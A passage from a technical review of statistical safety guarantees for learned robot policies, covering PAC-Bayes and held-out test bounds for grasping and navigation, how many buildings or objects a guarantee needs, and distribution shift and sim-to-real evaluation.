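Doubling the pushing environments to 2,000 raised the guarantees to 90.4 and 81.0 percent. On the hard task, the simulated success rate stayed at 86.4 percent, so the extra environments tightened the bound without improving the policy.

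The mug guarantee is the strongest of the three, but its 500 training mugs are variations on fewer than 50 shapes. The team divided 50 mug models among demonstrations, training and testing, and randomly stretched or shrank each one to make many more. The bound applies to new variations on the training shapes. The evidence for mugs of a new design is the 98.4 percent test result, which used different base models, and the results on 25 real mugs.

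If the training set had 17 base shapes and grasps of each shape either always succeeded or always failed, 17 successes out of 17 would bound the failure rate at 24 percent with 99 percent confidence, compared with the published 7 percent. Real failures also depend on size and position, so the bound would probably weaken by less than this.

On the easy pushing task, two of the three physical results fell below the guaranteed 88.8 percent. Ren and colleagues suspect noise in the real depth images and small differences between simulated and real motion. Chance could also explain the results, since a policy with a true success rate of 88.8 percent would succeed in 12 or fewer of 15 trials almost a quarter of the time. The two figures also differ slightly in what they measure, because the bound uses a graded cost based on how far the box ends up from the target. A near miss gets a low cost but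 still counts as a failure in the physical trials. The bound applies to the simulator, so even a clear shortfall on the real arm would not contradict the theorem.

### Dex-Net's robustness score

Many grasping systems give each possible grasp a score that looks like a probability of success. An influential example is the system that Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Dex-Net 2.0*. They define the robustness of a grasp u, given a depth image y, as

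Q(u, y) = the expected value of S given u and y,

where S is 1 if the grasp succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is in one way what a user wants, because it concerns the object in front of the camera and not an average over many objects.

The expectation depends on a model of everything uncertain. In Dex-Net 2.0, the object is one of 1,500 computer models, each equally likely and resting in a stable pose. The coefficient of friction follows a bell curve around 0.5, and the depth image has random noise. A grasp counts as a success if the gripper hits nothing and a measure of the forces the grasp can resist, averaged over errors in position and friction, exceeds a threshold. Dex-Net 2.0 uses 6.7 million examples generated from this model to train a network with 18 million parameters to predict Q. The robot scores several hundred possible grasps and carries out the best one it can reach.

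On a physical robot, the system succeeded in 80 percent of 50 trials on ten new household objects. An improved search for the best grasp raised the rate to 94 percent in 100 trials on 40 objects. Of the 69 grasps in that test with a score above 50 percent, 68 succeeded.

The scores themselves were not accurate probabilities, though. The other 31 grasps scored 50 percent or less, but 26 of them succeeded. Such underestimates do no harm, but the network can also overestimate. Mahler and colleagues report failures where the depth camera missed a thin part of the object, so the space looked free, and others where the network did not detect that a finger would hit the object. On held-out synthetic examples, the network classified 85.7 percent of grasps correctly. Choosing the highest of several hundred scores also favours grasps whose scores are too high.

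The method does not limit how far the network's score can be from the true probability, so it guarantees nothing about a new object. The physical trials could support a guarantee if the objects were a random sample. With one failure in 69 independent trials, the failure rate for grasps that the network scores above 50 percent would be at most about 9 percent, with 99 percent confidence. But the 100 trials used only 40 objects, so some objects were repeated, and the team did not draw the objects at random from a wider population.

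More elaborate estimates of risk have the same limitation. Enwerem and colleagues built a planner that keeps a probability distribution over friction and the object's pose, and updates it as the fingers touch the object. In simulated trials, its success rate fell from 100 percent when friction varied moderately to 54 percent when objects were either very slippery or very rough. The planner also underestimated how often its grasps would fail when something pushed or twisted the object. It predicted failure rates of 18 percent in the first case and 54 percent in the second, but the actual rates were 27 and 65 percent.

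### Work from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no worst-case proof for a learned policy that turns an image into a grasp. Several recent systems instead try to detect unreliable grasps. *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (2025) compares three estimates of an object's pose and trains small networks to predict from their disagreement whether a grasp will succeed. It trains the networks on about 3,000 simulated grasps for each of two grippers.

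Other systems use conformal prediction without meeting the conditions for a guarantee. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot searches containers for a requested object. It considers a grasp only when exactly one explanation of what it has seen remains plausible and fits the request. The threshold for "plausible", a probability of about 6 percent, comes from 20 calibration episodes. The researchers had seen those episodes while developing the system, so they claim no formal coverage for the rule.

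*Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) labels a chosen grasp as "success", "failure" or "could be either", and conformal prediction can ensure that the label is correct for, say, 90 percent of grasps. That rate covers all grasps together and may not hold for those labelled "success", which are the ones a user cares about. If 200 of 1,000 grasps get that label, all 100 permitted errors could be among those 200. The calibration images also came from short sequences of related frames, so the paper calls its results "descriptive test-set estimates, not formal selective guarantees".

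The closest recent work to a certified grasp uses a hand-designed controller. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Grasp Execution Without a Planner*, give the controller an exact model of the object and a list of good grasps for it. Each safety rule is a function h of the joint angles that is positive when the arm is safe, for example the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller picks the joint speeds closest to the ones it wants that also satisfy

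rate of change of h ≥ −αh, for a fixed positive α.

The arm must move more slowly as it nears the limit, so a safety margin h that starts positive never falls below zero. Grasping requires contact, which would break the rule that keeps the hand clear of the object. The controller therefore uses different rules in each of four modes (reach, close, hold and lift), so that no single mode's equations include the sudden change at contact.

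Another rule protects the grasp's margin, which the paper defines as the smallest disturbance that could break the grasp at a pessimistic level of friction. The theorem guarantees that this margin falls by no more than 0.02 after the hand takes hold. But the margins reported for individual successful grasps are only about 0.002 to 0.004, so a grasp could lose its entire margin without violating the theorem. In practice, the median grasp kept 94 percent of its margin.

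In simulation, the controller lifted 46 of 50 objects, or 45 with the quality rule switched on. The safety theorem assumes that the controller updates continuously. In one cluttered scene at full speed, the arm moved so far between updates that it passed 4.5 centimetres into an obstacle. Cutting the speed limits to a quarter prevented this. The theorem also takes the object's shape and position as given, so it does not cover errors in estimating them from a camera.

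## How many buildings and objects a guarantee needs

A robot guaranteed to lift at least 93 percent of mugs may still drop or miss about one in 14. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate requires more data, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Testing a finished policy

Suppose engineers freeze a policy and run it once in each of n environments, which they drew independently and did not use in training. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. Let c be the rate at which this chance equals δ:

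(1 − c)^n = δ.

A policy that fails more often than c would have less than a δ chance of such a clean record. Engineers who respond to a clean record by declaring the failure rate to be at most c therefore make a false declaration with probability at most δ. For small c, taking logarithms gives

c ≈ ln(1/δ)/n,

which is 4.6/n at 99 percent confidence. A clean record in 1,000 buildings thus bounds the failure rate at 0.46 percent.

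Cutting δ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, which raises the confidence from 99 to 99.99 percent, only doubles the number of buildings needed, while cutting the failure rate by the same factor of 100 takes 100 times as many.

If the robot fails k times, the bound c is the solution of

the sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) · cⁱ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

The table gives the number of environments needed at 99 percent confidence. The last column is for a PAC-Bayes bound calculated with the KL inverse, with no failures in training and a KL term of 50.

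| Failure rate to guarantee | Test with no failures | Test with 1 failure | Test with 10 failures | PAC-Bayes, KL term of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 460 | 660 | 2,000 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 percent | 4,600 | 6,600 | 20,100 | 61,000 |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | 20 million | 64 million |

The smallest test, which uses 4,600 buildings and permits no failures, is also the hardest to pass. A policy that fails in exactly 0.1 percent of buildings has only a 1 percent chance of passing. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.0023 percent, which is 44 times lower than the rate the test guarantees. A test of 20,100 buildings that permits ten failures is easier to pass, because a policy with a true failure rate of 0.035 percent has a 90 percent chance. Engineers therefore have to either collect more buildings or develop a much better policy.

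### How many test buildings match a PAC-Bayes bound

With 1,000 buildings, no failures and a KL term of 50, PAC-Bayes bounds the failure rate at 5.7 percent. A separate test on 79 buildings with no failures gives the same bound and leaves the other 921 for training.

More generally, suppose both methods observe the same failure rate. A test on m buildings then gives about the same bound as PAC-Bayes on N buildings when

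m/N = ln(1/δ) / (KL + ln(2√N/δ)).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the test needs 8 percent as many buildings as the PAC-Bayes bound if the KL term is 50, and 36 percent as many if it is 3.9. Even with a KL term of zero, the test needs only 53 percent as many, because the logarithm in the PAC-Bayes formula is larger than the one in the test formula.

Whether to hold buildings back thus depends on how much worse the policy would be without them in training. Giving up 8 percent of the training buildings would probably do little harm, since even a tenfold change in their number can make little difference. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues trained a robot to find objects in computer-generated houses and then tested it in houses designed by artists. It succeeded in 18.6 percent of runs after training in 100 houses and 17.2 percent after 1,000, but 27.0 percent after 10,000.

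The choice between PAC-Bayes and a held-out test is less clear when the test would use a third or a half of the environments. The furniture-avoiding robot of Ren and colleagues succeeded in 79.1 percent of new environments after training in 500, and its PAC-Bayes guarantee with 1,000 environments was 74.1 percent. If the team had trained in 500 and tested in the other 500, a success rate of 79.1 percent would have given a guarantee of about 74.5 percent. The two guarantees are almost equal because the KL term was under 8. PAC-Bayes is most useful in this range, where a good prior keeps the penalty small and every extra environment improves the policy.

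### Using the same test buildings again

The test formula requires that the test results had no influence on the policy. Suppose the robot hits a glass door in one of 1,000 test buildings, and an engineer retrains it on pictures of glass doors and repeats the test in the same buildings. A second test without collisions would not support a bound of 0.46 percent, because the engineer has fixed the one fault that these buildings happened to reveal.

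Engineers can test several policies in the same buildings and still calculate a valid bound. If they fix 20 policies in advance, test them all and keep one that never failed, they must divide δ by 20. The bound on its failure rate becomes ln(20/δ)/n, or 0.76 percent for 1,000 buildings with δ = 0.01.

The bound is looser if each version depends on the results of the last. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions in turn and learns only whether each did better than the one before. The possible sequences of answers could have led to fewer than 2²⁰ different versions, so dividing δ by 2²⁰ covers them all and gives a bound of 1.8 percent. An engineer who watches recordings of the failures learns far more than one yes-or-no answer per test. The possible versions then can't be usefully counted, and the buildings used in those tests have become training data.

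Public benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale. The *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* paper reports that a yearly contest in finding objects in scanned homes drew 400 submissions in 2021 and 1,022 in 2022. If all 1,022 ran in the same test homes and no team learned from earlier scores, a valid bound for the winner would need two and a half times as many homes as a bound for a single policy. Teams do learn from earlier scores, so the winner's bound would need even more homes than that.

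### Fifty trials on a real robot

Most researchers who work with physical robots cannot collect failure-free results from thousands of environments. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that researchers commonly use fewer than 50 runs to evaluate a policy that learned from human demonstrations. They aim to learn as much as possible about the policy's performance from those few runs.

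Their bound on the success rate is sharper than the standard binomial bound, which is slightly too cautious because the number of successes must be a whole number, so the confidence level jumps from one value to the next. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes smooths out the jumps and gives exactly the confidence the user asked for. Because of the random number, two people with the same results can get slightly different bounds. The team also worked out how far, on average, the bound falls below the true success rate in the worst case, so a user can choose the number of runs before starting.

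They tested it on a robot that had learned, with nothing else on the table, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gives a success rate of at least 64.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5 percent. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60 percent could accept the robot only in the first setting.

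These figures cover new runs in the same two settings, but not other kitchens, because all 50 runs in each setting used one sink and one table. A bound can depend heavily on details such as colour. In the team's simulations, changing the colours of the can and the floor badly hurt one policy, while changing the colour of a cube hardly affected another. The team concludes that intuition is a poor guide to which changes matter and that one has to test in the new setting.

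Vincent and colleagues warn that engineers must fix the number of runs and the way of choosing starting positions before testing begins, because otherwise they could keep testing until the results look good. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding in all of its first 459 runs. But if the engineer restarts the count after every failure, a streak of 459 successes will eventually occur, on average after about 10,000 runs. A change in conditions during the test, such as the light fading at sunset, also breaks the guarantee's assumptions.

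Many papers do not report enough information to calculate any bound. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands and found that only 70 reported the number of trials behind a success rate. The number matters a great deal when there are few trials, because 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent, at 99 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 21 percent.

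### Counting buildings instead of images

A simulator can run the robot inside scanned buildings, so a collection of scans can replace thousands of visits. The sample size for a guarantee about new buildings is the number of buildings in the collection, however many images or runs they provide.

*Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) contains 194,400 images with depth from 90 buildings. *Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) contains 572 buildings with 1,447 floors, and *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,000 buildings. HM3D is still the largest collection, according to a survey of the field, *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025).

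Synthetic houses are more plentiful. Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses for training and another 2,000 for validation and testing. An older collection, SUNCG, has 45,622 scenes that people designed on a computer, according to *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (2018).

The table gives the best bound each collection could support at 99 percent confidence, assuming that the robot never fails, that none of the buildings were used in training, and that the buildings are independent draws from the population of interest.

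| Collection | Buildings | Other published count | Best bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D | 90 | 194,400 images | 5.0% |
| Matterport3D, test buildings | 18 | | 23% |
| Gibson | 572 | 1,447 floors | 0.80% |
| Gibson, good scans only | 106 | | 4.3% |
| HM3D | 1,000 | 10,600 rooms | 0.46% |
| HM3D, test buildings | 100 | 2,500 runs | 4.5% |
| HM3D, buildings with labelled objects | 216 | 142,646 labelled objects | 2.1% |
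| ProcTHOR-10K (generated) | 10,000 | | 0.046% |
| SUNCG (designed) | 45,622 | 5.7 million placed objects | 0.010% |

The rows for test buildings are the realistic ones, since researchers normally train on the other buildings. Even if a controller succeeded in all 18 test buildings of Matterport3D, the results would not rule out a failure rate of 23 percent.

On the HM3D test set, the bound on a robot's failure rate depends heavily on whether each run or each building counts as one data point. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a simulated robot with a depth camera and access to its exact position to travel to a given point. It succeeded in 99 percent of 2,500 test runs. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would be at most 1.7 percent with 99 percent confidence. But the runs took place in 100 buildings, with 25 runs in each. Treating the share of failed runs in each building as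 one data point gives a bound of 7.4 percent.

More runs in the same buildings do not bring in new buildings, although they do help to some extent. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same building, from 0 if the building makes no difference to 1 if it settles the result. For estimating an average, 25 runs in each of 100 buildings are then worth

2,500/(1 + 24ρ)

independent runs. That is 735 runs for ρ = 0.1 and 192 for ρ = 0.5. Engineers rarely know ρ in advance, so the bound based on 100 buildings is the one they can defend.

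A count of scenes can also include the same room more than once. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count 1,613 scenes in ScanNet, another widely used collection, but in 2017 Chang and colleagues counted only 707 distinct rooms in it. An engineer can learn little about other rooms from two scans of the same room.

A guarantee of 0.1 percent would require 4,600 buildings, all kept for testing, which is more than four and a half times the number in HM3D. Choosing, checking and releasing HM3D's 1,000 scans took over 800 hours of work, not counting the scanning.

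### Counting objects instead of grasps

Grasping datasets have an even wider gap between the advertised number and the useful one, which is the number of distinct objects. The 6.7 million training examples of Mahler and colleagues come from 1,500 object models, of which 129 are laser scans of real objects and the rest are synthetic. *ACRONYM* (2020) has 17.7 million simulated grasps, about 2,000 for each of 8,872 objects. GraspNet-1Billion has more than a billion grasp labels, but *Efficient Heatmap-Guided 6-Dof Grasp Detection in Cluttered Scenes* (2024) points out that they cover only 88 objects, many with similar shapes. A newer dataset, *GraspFactory* (2025), tests each model on 353 objects with 100 grasps per object.

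| Collection | Objects | Grasps or images | Best bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraspNet-1Billion | 88 | Over 1 billion | 5.1% |
| GraspFactory, test objects | 353 | 35,300 | 1.3% |
| Dex-Net 2.0 | 1,500 | 6.7 million | 0.31% |
| ACRONYM | 8,872 | 17.7 million | 0.052% |
| ShapeNet | Over 50,000 | | 0.009% |

The 88 objects in GraspNet-1Billion justify a bound of one in 20. Mistakenly treating the dataset's billion labels as independent samples would give a bound of about one in 200 million.

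Objects are easier to collect than buildings, and ACRONYM and ShapeNet each have enough of them for a guarantee of 0.1 percent for new objects. But ACRONYM's 8,872 objects fall into only 262 categories. If a robot's success depended only on an object's category, a guarantee for new categories would have a sample size of 262, and the best bound would be 1.7 percent.

The *GraspFactory* experiments suggest that such families matter. In a simulated comparison, a network trained on ACRONYM did worse on every object than one trained on the newer GraspFactory data. It came close only on shapes such as a strut, which consists of a box and a cylinder, both common in ACRONYM. On complex shapes, it proposed grasps in which the gripper would pass through the object.

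Putting the same objects into new arrangements also adds less to the sample size than it seems to. The 2024 paper on cluttered scenes uses 500 piles of six to eight objects drawn from a set of 300, so each object appears in about 12 piles. The 500 piles could support a guarantee for new piles of the same 300 objects. For a guarantee about piles of unfamiliar objects, the sample size is at most 300, and probably less because several objects share each pile.

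### What generated houses can certify

A program that generates houses appears to solve the shortage. Deitke and colleagues produced 10,000 houses in one hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. At that speed, generating the 4.6 million houses needed for a one-in-a-million guarantee would take 19 days. Simulating one 500-step run in each house would take another eight days on eight graphics processors, at the speed they measured for large houses and not counting the robot's own computation. A team could therefore have the guarantee within a month.

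The guarantee would hold for new houses from the same generator. The generator starts from one of 16 lists of rooms, such as "one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room". It divides a floor plan to match, adds doors and lights, and fills the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects. It can produce a huge number of houses, but they all follow the same rules and contain furniture from the same library. If the library has no chair with thin metal legs that the robot cannot see, no generated house will have one. SUNCG has the same weakness, since its 5.7 million placed objects are copies of 2,644 models, an average of more than 2,000 copies per model.

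The team's own results show how much a generator's houses can differ from real ones. They stopped training once the robot found its target object in 80 percent of runs in the generated houses. With no further training, the robot that had learned in 10,000 houses succeeded in 9.7 percent of runs in scanned homes from HM3D. A bound computed from new generated houses might have put its failure rate near 20 percent and been valid for the generator, even though the robot failed in about 90 percent of runs in the scans. Additional training in scanned homes raised a similar robot's success rate from 9 to 53 percent, so the generated houses were useful for initial training but a poor basis for a guarantee.

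### Why scanned homes are not a random sample

Scans of real homes avoid the generator's rules, but they are not a random sample. HM3D could include only buildings that somebody had scanned with a particular make of camera. Fifteen volunteers then rated each candidate from 1 to 5. They considered holes in the scan, how realistic and dense the furniture was, objects a person might use, and the number of closed doors, which cut off parts of a building. Three experts sorted the highly rated scans and selected buildings with varied numbers of floors.

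These criteria are sensible for a training set, but they remove some of the cases that matter for a guarantee. A home with most of its doors shut is harder for a robot and less likely to be in the sample. Mirrors and windows cause errors in depth cameras and also leave defects in scans, so selecting for clean scans may favour homes with fewer mirrors and windows.

The homes are also large. Buildings average 365 square metres of floor in HM3D and 517 in Matterport3D, whereas Deitke and colleagues hired artists to imitate real homes, and the houses they designed were about 111. Deitke and colleagues describe both Gibson and HM3D as biased towards large houses. Owners also had to agree to share their scans, and nothing suggests that those who agreed live in typical homes.

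The binomial formula requires buildings to be drawn at random from the target population, but nobody knows what chance each building had of entering these collections. This is true even of HM3D, which is far more varied than any generator's output, with homes, shops and offices from 38 countries. The bounds in the table therefore apply to a hypothetical population of buildings that would have passed the same selection. A company could get a better guarantee for its own customers from a modest number of homes, if it drew them at random from its customer list and every owner it picked agreed. With no failures in a hundred such homes, the bound for those customers would be 4.5 percent.

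### Saving real environments with a generated prior

Generated environments can still reduce the number of real ones that a guarantee needs. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses generated environments to build the prior for a PAC-Bayes bound. Because the prior is fixed in advance, a bad generator can loosen the bound but cannot make it false.

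Their method generates 50 artificial datasets of 50 environments each and trains one network on each dataset. It fixes the random numbers used in training, so a given dataset always produces the same network. It uses the real environments only to weight these 50 networks. That step is the same as in Veer and Majumdar's method, so the KL term is again at most 3.9.

The team compared the two methods on Veer and Majumdar's simulated drone. The earlier method used up 480 of the real environments to make its prior. The table gives bounds on the average cost at 99 percent confidence, where the cost is again the share of the flight remaining at a crash.

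| Real environments | Bound, generated prior | Estimated true cost | Bound, earlier method | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

With 980 real environments, the new method gives about the same bound as the earlier one does with 4,480. Much of the improvement comes from the controllers flying better. The new method's bound is 7 percentage points above the true cost in the first row and 3 points above it in the last, compared with 10 and 3 for the earlier method, so the two bounds are equally tight when there is plenty of data.

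The generator in this test matched the "real" obstacle courses unusually well. Those courses were also simulated, with 23 cylinders each, and the generator drew the size, position and angle of its cylinders from the same distributions, changing only their number. The results in the table are for 30 cylinders, which made practice harder than the real task. Agarwal and colleagues tried six different cylinder counts. Picking the best one after seeing the bounds strictly requires dividing δ by six, which by the paper's formula would raise the 20.9 percent by less than one percentage point.

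Their second test is more convincing on this point because the generated objects clearly differed from the real ones. The generator produced hollow cylinders without handles, while the real objects were the same 500 ShapeNet mugs that Ren and colleagues had used. The guaranteed success rate was 94.6 percent, compared with 93 percent for the earlier method, and a physical arm lifted mugs in 29 of 30 attempts. The paper gives δ as 0.99 for this guarantee, which would mean a confidence of 1 percent, but this is presumably a misprint for 0.01, the value it uses for the drone.

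Both tests use a formula that is about twice as loose as the KL inverse when there are no failures. If a policy with a KL term of 3.9 never failed on the 500 mugs, the paper's formula would bound its failure rate at 4.9 percent and the KL inverse at 2.4 percent. A finished policy that never failed on 500 fresh mugs would have a bound of 0.9 percent. The generated prior therefore narrows but does not close the gap between PAC-Bayes and a separate test. Generated objects could also help with a separate test, since a team that trains only on them can keep every real object for testing.

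### The rates that aviation asks for

No regulator has set a failure rate for robots that cross living rooms or lift mugs. Aviation regulators do state numbers, which makes aviation a useful comparison even though a crashed aircraft matters more than a dropped mug. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a failure that could destroy the aircraft to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. For the next most serious class of failures, the figure is one in ten million.

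These rates are per hour, so the independent unit is an hour of flight, not a building. By the same formula, showing a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years for one aircraft. This standard also applies to neural networks used in a cockpit. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined how one might approve such networks in their 2020 study *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, with a camera system that guides a landing as their main example.

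Aircraft engineers reach such rates by analysing how each part can fail, rather than by testing whole systems, and by adding backups so that an accident requires several failures at once. If a robot had two obstacle detectors that each missed an obstacle in one building in 1,000, and the misses were independent, both would fail together in one building in a million. Establishing the rate for each detector would take about 4,600 buildings, whereas establishing the combined rate by testing the pair together would take about 4.6 million.

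The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the two detectors fail independently. A camera and a laser sensor can both miss a glass door because light passes through it. Testing the detectors separately cannot rule out such shared failures, and confirming the combined rate by testing them together would again take 4.6 million buildings. Without that test, the evidence for independence has to come from knowledge of how the sensors work.

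## When deployment differs from the data

All the statistical guarantees described so far assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data. Under a distribution shift, they can fail without warning. The bound stays the same because its formula doesn't depend on the new conditions, and δ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. The robot may show no sign of trouble either, since a neural network outputs an action for any image, however unfamiliar.

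Suppose sampled buildings gave a bound of 12 percent on the failure rate, but a fifth of the buildings where the robot now works are of a kind absent from the original source. Even if the other four fifths match the old distribution, the failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 12 + 20, or about 30 percent. The same reasoning applies to a PAC-Bayes bound, a test on held-out buildings and a conformal error bound.

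### Allowing for a shift of known size

Majumdar and colleagues extended their PAC-Bayes bound to new distributions D′ that are close to the training distribution D. They assume that

KL(D′‖D) = the average of ln(D′(E)/D(E)) over environments E from D′ ≤ B.

Failure rates cannot differ more, by this measure, than the distributions of environments that produce them. If c is the failure rate under D and c′ the rate under D′, then

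kl(c′‖c) ≤ B,

where kl is the same measure as in the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. The final calculation therefore has two steps. The ordinary bound gives the largest plausible c, and the inequality then gives the largest c′. With an ordinary bound of 7 percent and B = 0.0819, the result is about 19.4 percent.

Training uses a looser formula that is easier to minimise. If R is the square-root term of the ordinary bound, it is

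c′ ≤ B + ln( average of exp(C) over the training environments + (e − 1)R ).

The team tested the method on their simulated vehicle with a depth sensor. All the obstacles in each environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. The training distribution favoured small obstacles, while the new distribution made every radius equally likely, which raised the average radius by 11 centimetres.

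Both distributions had known formulas, so the divergence could be calculated exactly. Let u be the radius, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its density was u^(−0.2) · (1 − u)^0.25 / 1.032 in training and 1 afterwards. Under the new distribution, ln u and ln(1 − u) both average −1, so the divergence is

ln 1.032 − 0.2 + 0.25 ≈ 0.082,

or 0.0819 with more precise figures. The table gives the results, with true failure rates estimated from 100,000 environments.

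| Sampled environments | Ordinary bound, old obstacles | Robust bound, new obstacles | True failure rate of the robust policy, new obstacles | Ordinary bound after sampling the new obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

With 5,000 environments, the robust method guaranteed a success rate of 80.3 percent, and the vehicle achieved about 91.8 percent. The gap is wide because the guarantee covers every distribution within the stated divergence, including one where the obstacle courses that make this policy crash are more common. More data would not close the gap, because even if engineers knew the exact failure rate on the old obstacles, the guaranteed success rate on the new ones would be about 83 percent.

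The ordinary bound can fail unnoticed when the obstacles change. With 5,000 environments, the bound is 7.0 percent, but even a policy trained on the new obstacles hit them in 7.9 percent of runs, so applying the bound to those obstacles would almost certainly have been wrong. With only 500 environments, the bound happened to be loose enough to cover the change.

### Why the size of the shift is hard to know

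Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real homes, so B can't be calculated for them as Majumdar and colleagues did for obstacle radii. Estimating B from samples would require comparing the probabilities of whole buildings, each described by thousands of numbers. An engineer with enough new buildings to attempt this could test the robot in them instead. In the table, 500 environments from the new distribution gave a tighter bound than 10,000 from the old one, even with the divergence known.

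Guessing B is risky because even moderate changes can loosen the bound a great deal. If glass doors occur in 5 percent of the sampled buildings and 20 percent of the customers' buildings, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.14. A bound of 7 percent then becomes about 24 percent. If the original source contained no buildings with glass doors, the divergence is infinite and the method provides no guarantee.

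*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) avoids the infinite case by measuring the shift with the Wasserstein distance ρ, the smallest average distance that points in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If a policy's cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, the shift adds at most Lρ to its average cost, so training can favour policies with a smaller L.

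They object that the earlier method adds the same penalty regardless of the policy. This is true of its training formula, but the penalty in its final two-step bound varies with the policy's failure rate. A divergence of 0.0819 adds about 12 percentage points to a failure rate of 7 percent and only 6 points to a rate of 1 percent. Their own method is practical only for linear systems with random disturbances, where they can calculate a limit on L. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision generally has no finite L, and someone still has to specify ρ.

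### Detecting a shift from failures

An engineer who cannot measure a shift in advance can watch for its effects. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, compare a robot's costs in new environments with its PAC-Bayes bound. If the average cost over n runs exceeds the bound by τ, and the bound is valid, the probability of such a poor result without a harmful shift is at most

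exp(−2nτ²).

Researchers trained an arm to grasp mugs, with a bound of 10 percent on its failure rate, and then gave it bowls. Their test detected the change after three attempts on the physical arm and four in simulation. If the 10 percent bound still held, the probability of three failures in three attempts would be at most 0.8 percent. A second test checks for evidence that performance is no worse than before. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

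The test is not triggered by harmless changes, such as a new wall colour that the policy does not react to. But it can detect a harmful change only after failures occur, and small increases in the failure rate take many runs to detect. If the bound is 10 percent and the failure rate rises to 15 percent, a typical test needs about 600 runs to reach the 5 percent significance level. As with other fixed-length tests, checking after every run and stopping at the first alarm raises the rate of false alarms.

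This paper's bound applies to the single policy that the engineer draws and installs, unlike the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, but this requires a larger penalty. With 500 environments and δ = 0.01, the logarithm in the formula rises from 8.4 to 19.7.

### Simulation as a distribution shift

Many of the guarantees in earlier sections came from simulated runs, so applying them to a physical robot already involves a shift from the data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap (the difference between the simulated and real surroundings) from the performance gap (the difference in how well one policy does in each). According to the review, a simulator can't copy the real world exactly, but it doesn't need to, because it can get many details wrong without changing whether the robot succeeds.

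The KL method is little help for sim-to-real transfer, because the divergence is infinite if every real image contains sensor noise that the simulator never produces. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the difference between the simulated and real dynamics for each state and action, with a stated confidence. This bound covers the robot's motion, but a camera-guided policy's performance also depends on how simulated images differ from real ones.

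Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator's results without modelling the gap. They run n tests on the physical robot and recreate each one in simulation, then simulate N further cases. If Y is a real score and F the score of its simulated copy, the estimate of real performance is

(average of Y − F over the n pairs) + (average of F over the further simulations).

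For example, if the robot succeeds in 80 percent of 2,000 simulations but does 10 percentage points worse in the real tests than in simulated copies of those tests, the estimate is 70 percent. The simulator's bias cancels out on average, however large it is. The team then computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of tests. Their main method combines the two averages slightly differently to get a narrower interval.

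### How much real testing a simulator saves

The variance of this estimate is

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N.

More simulations shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks only with more real tests. With real tests alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n, so the simulator helps only if Y − F varies less than Y. That requires the correlation between real and simulated scores to exceed SD(F)/(2 SD(Y)), which is 0.5 if the two scores vary equally.

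Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and π₀, a large vision-language-action model. Each policy controlled a Franka arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. Partly successful attempts earned partial credit. Each experiment used 60 tests on the real arm.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of Y − F | Real tests saved |
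|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

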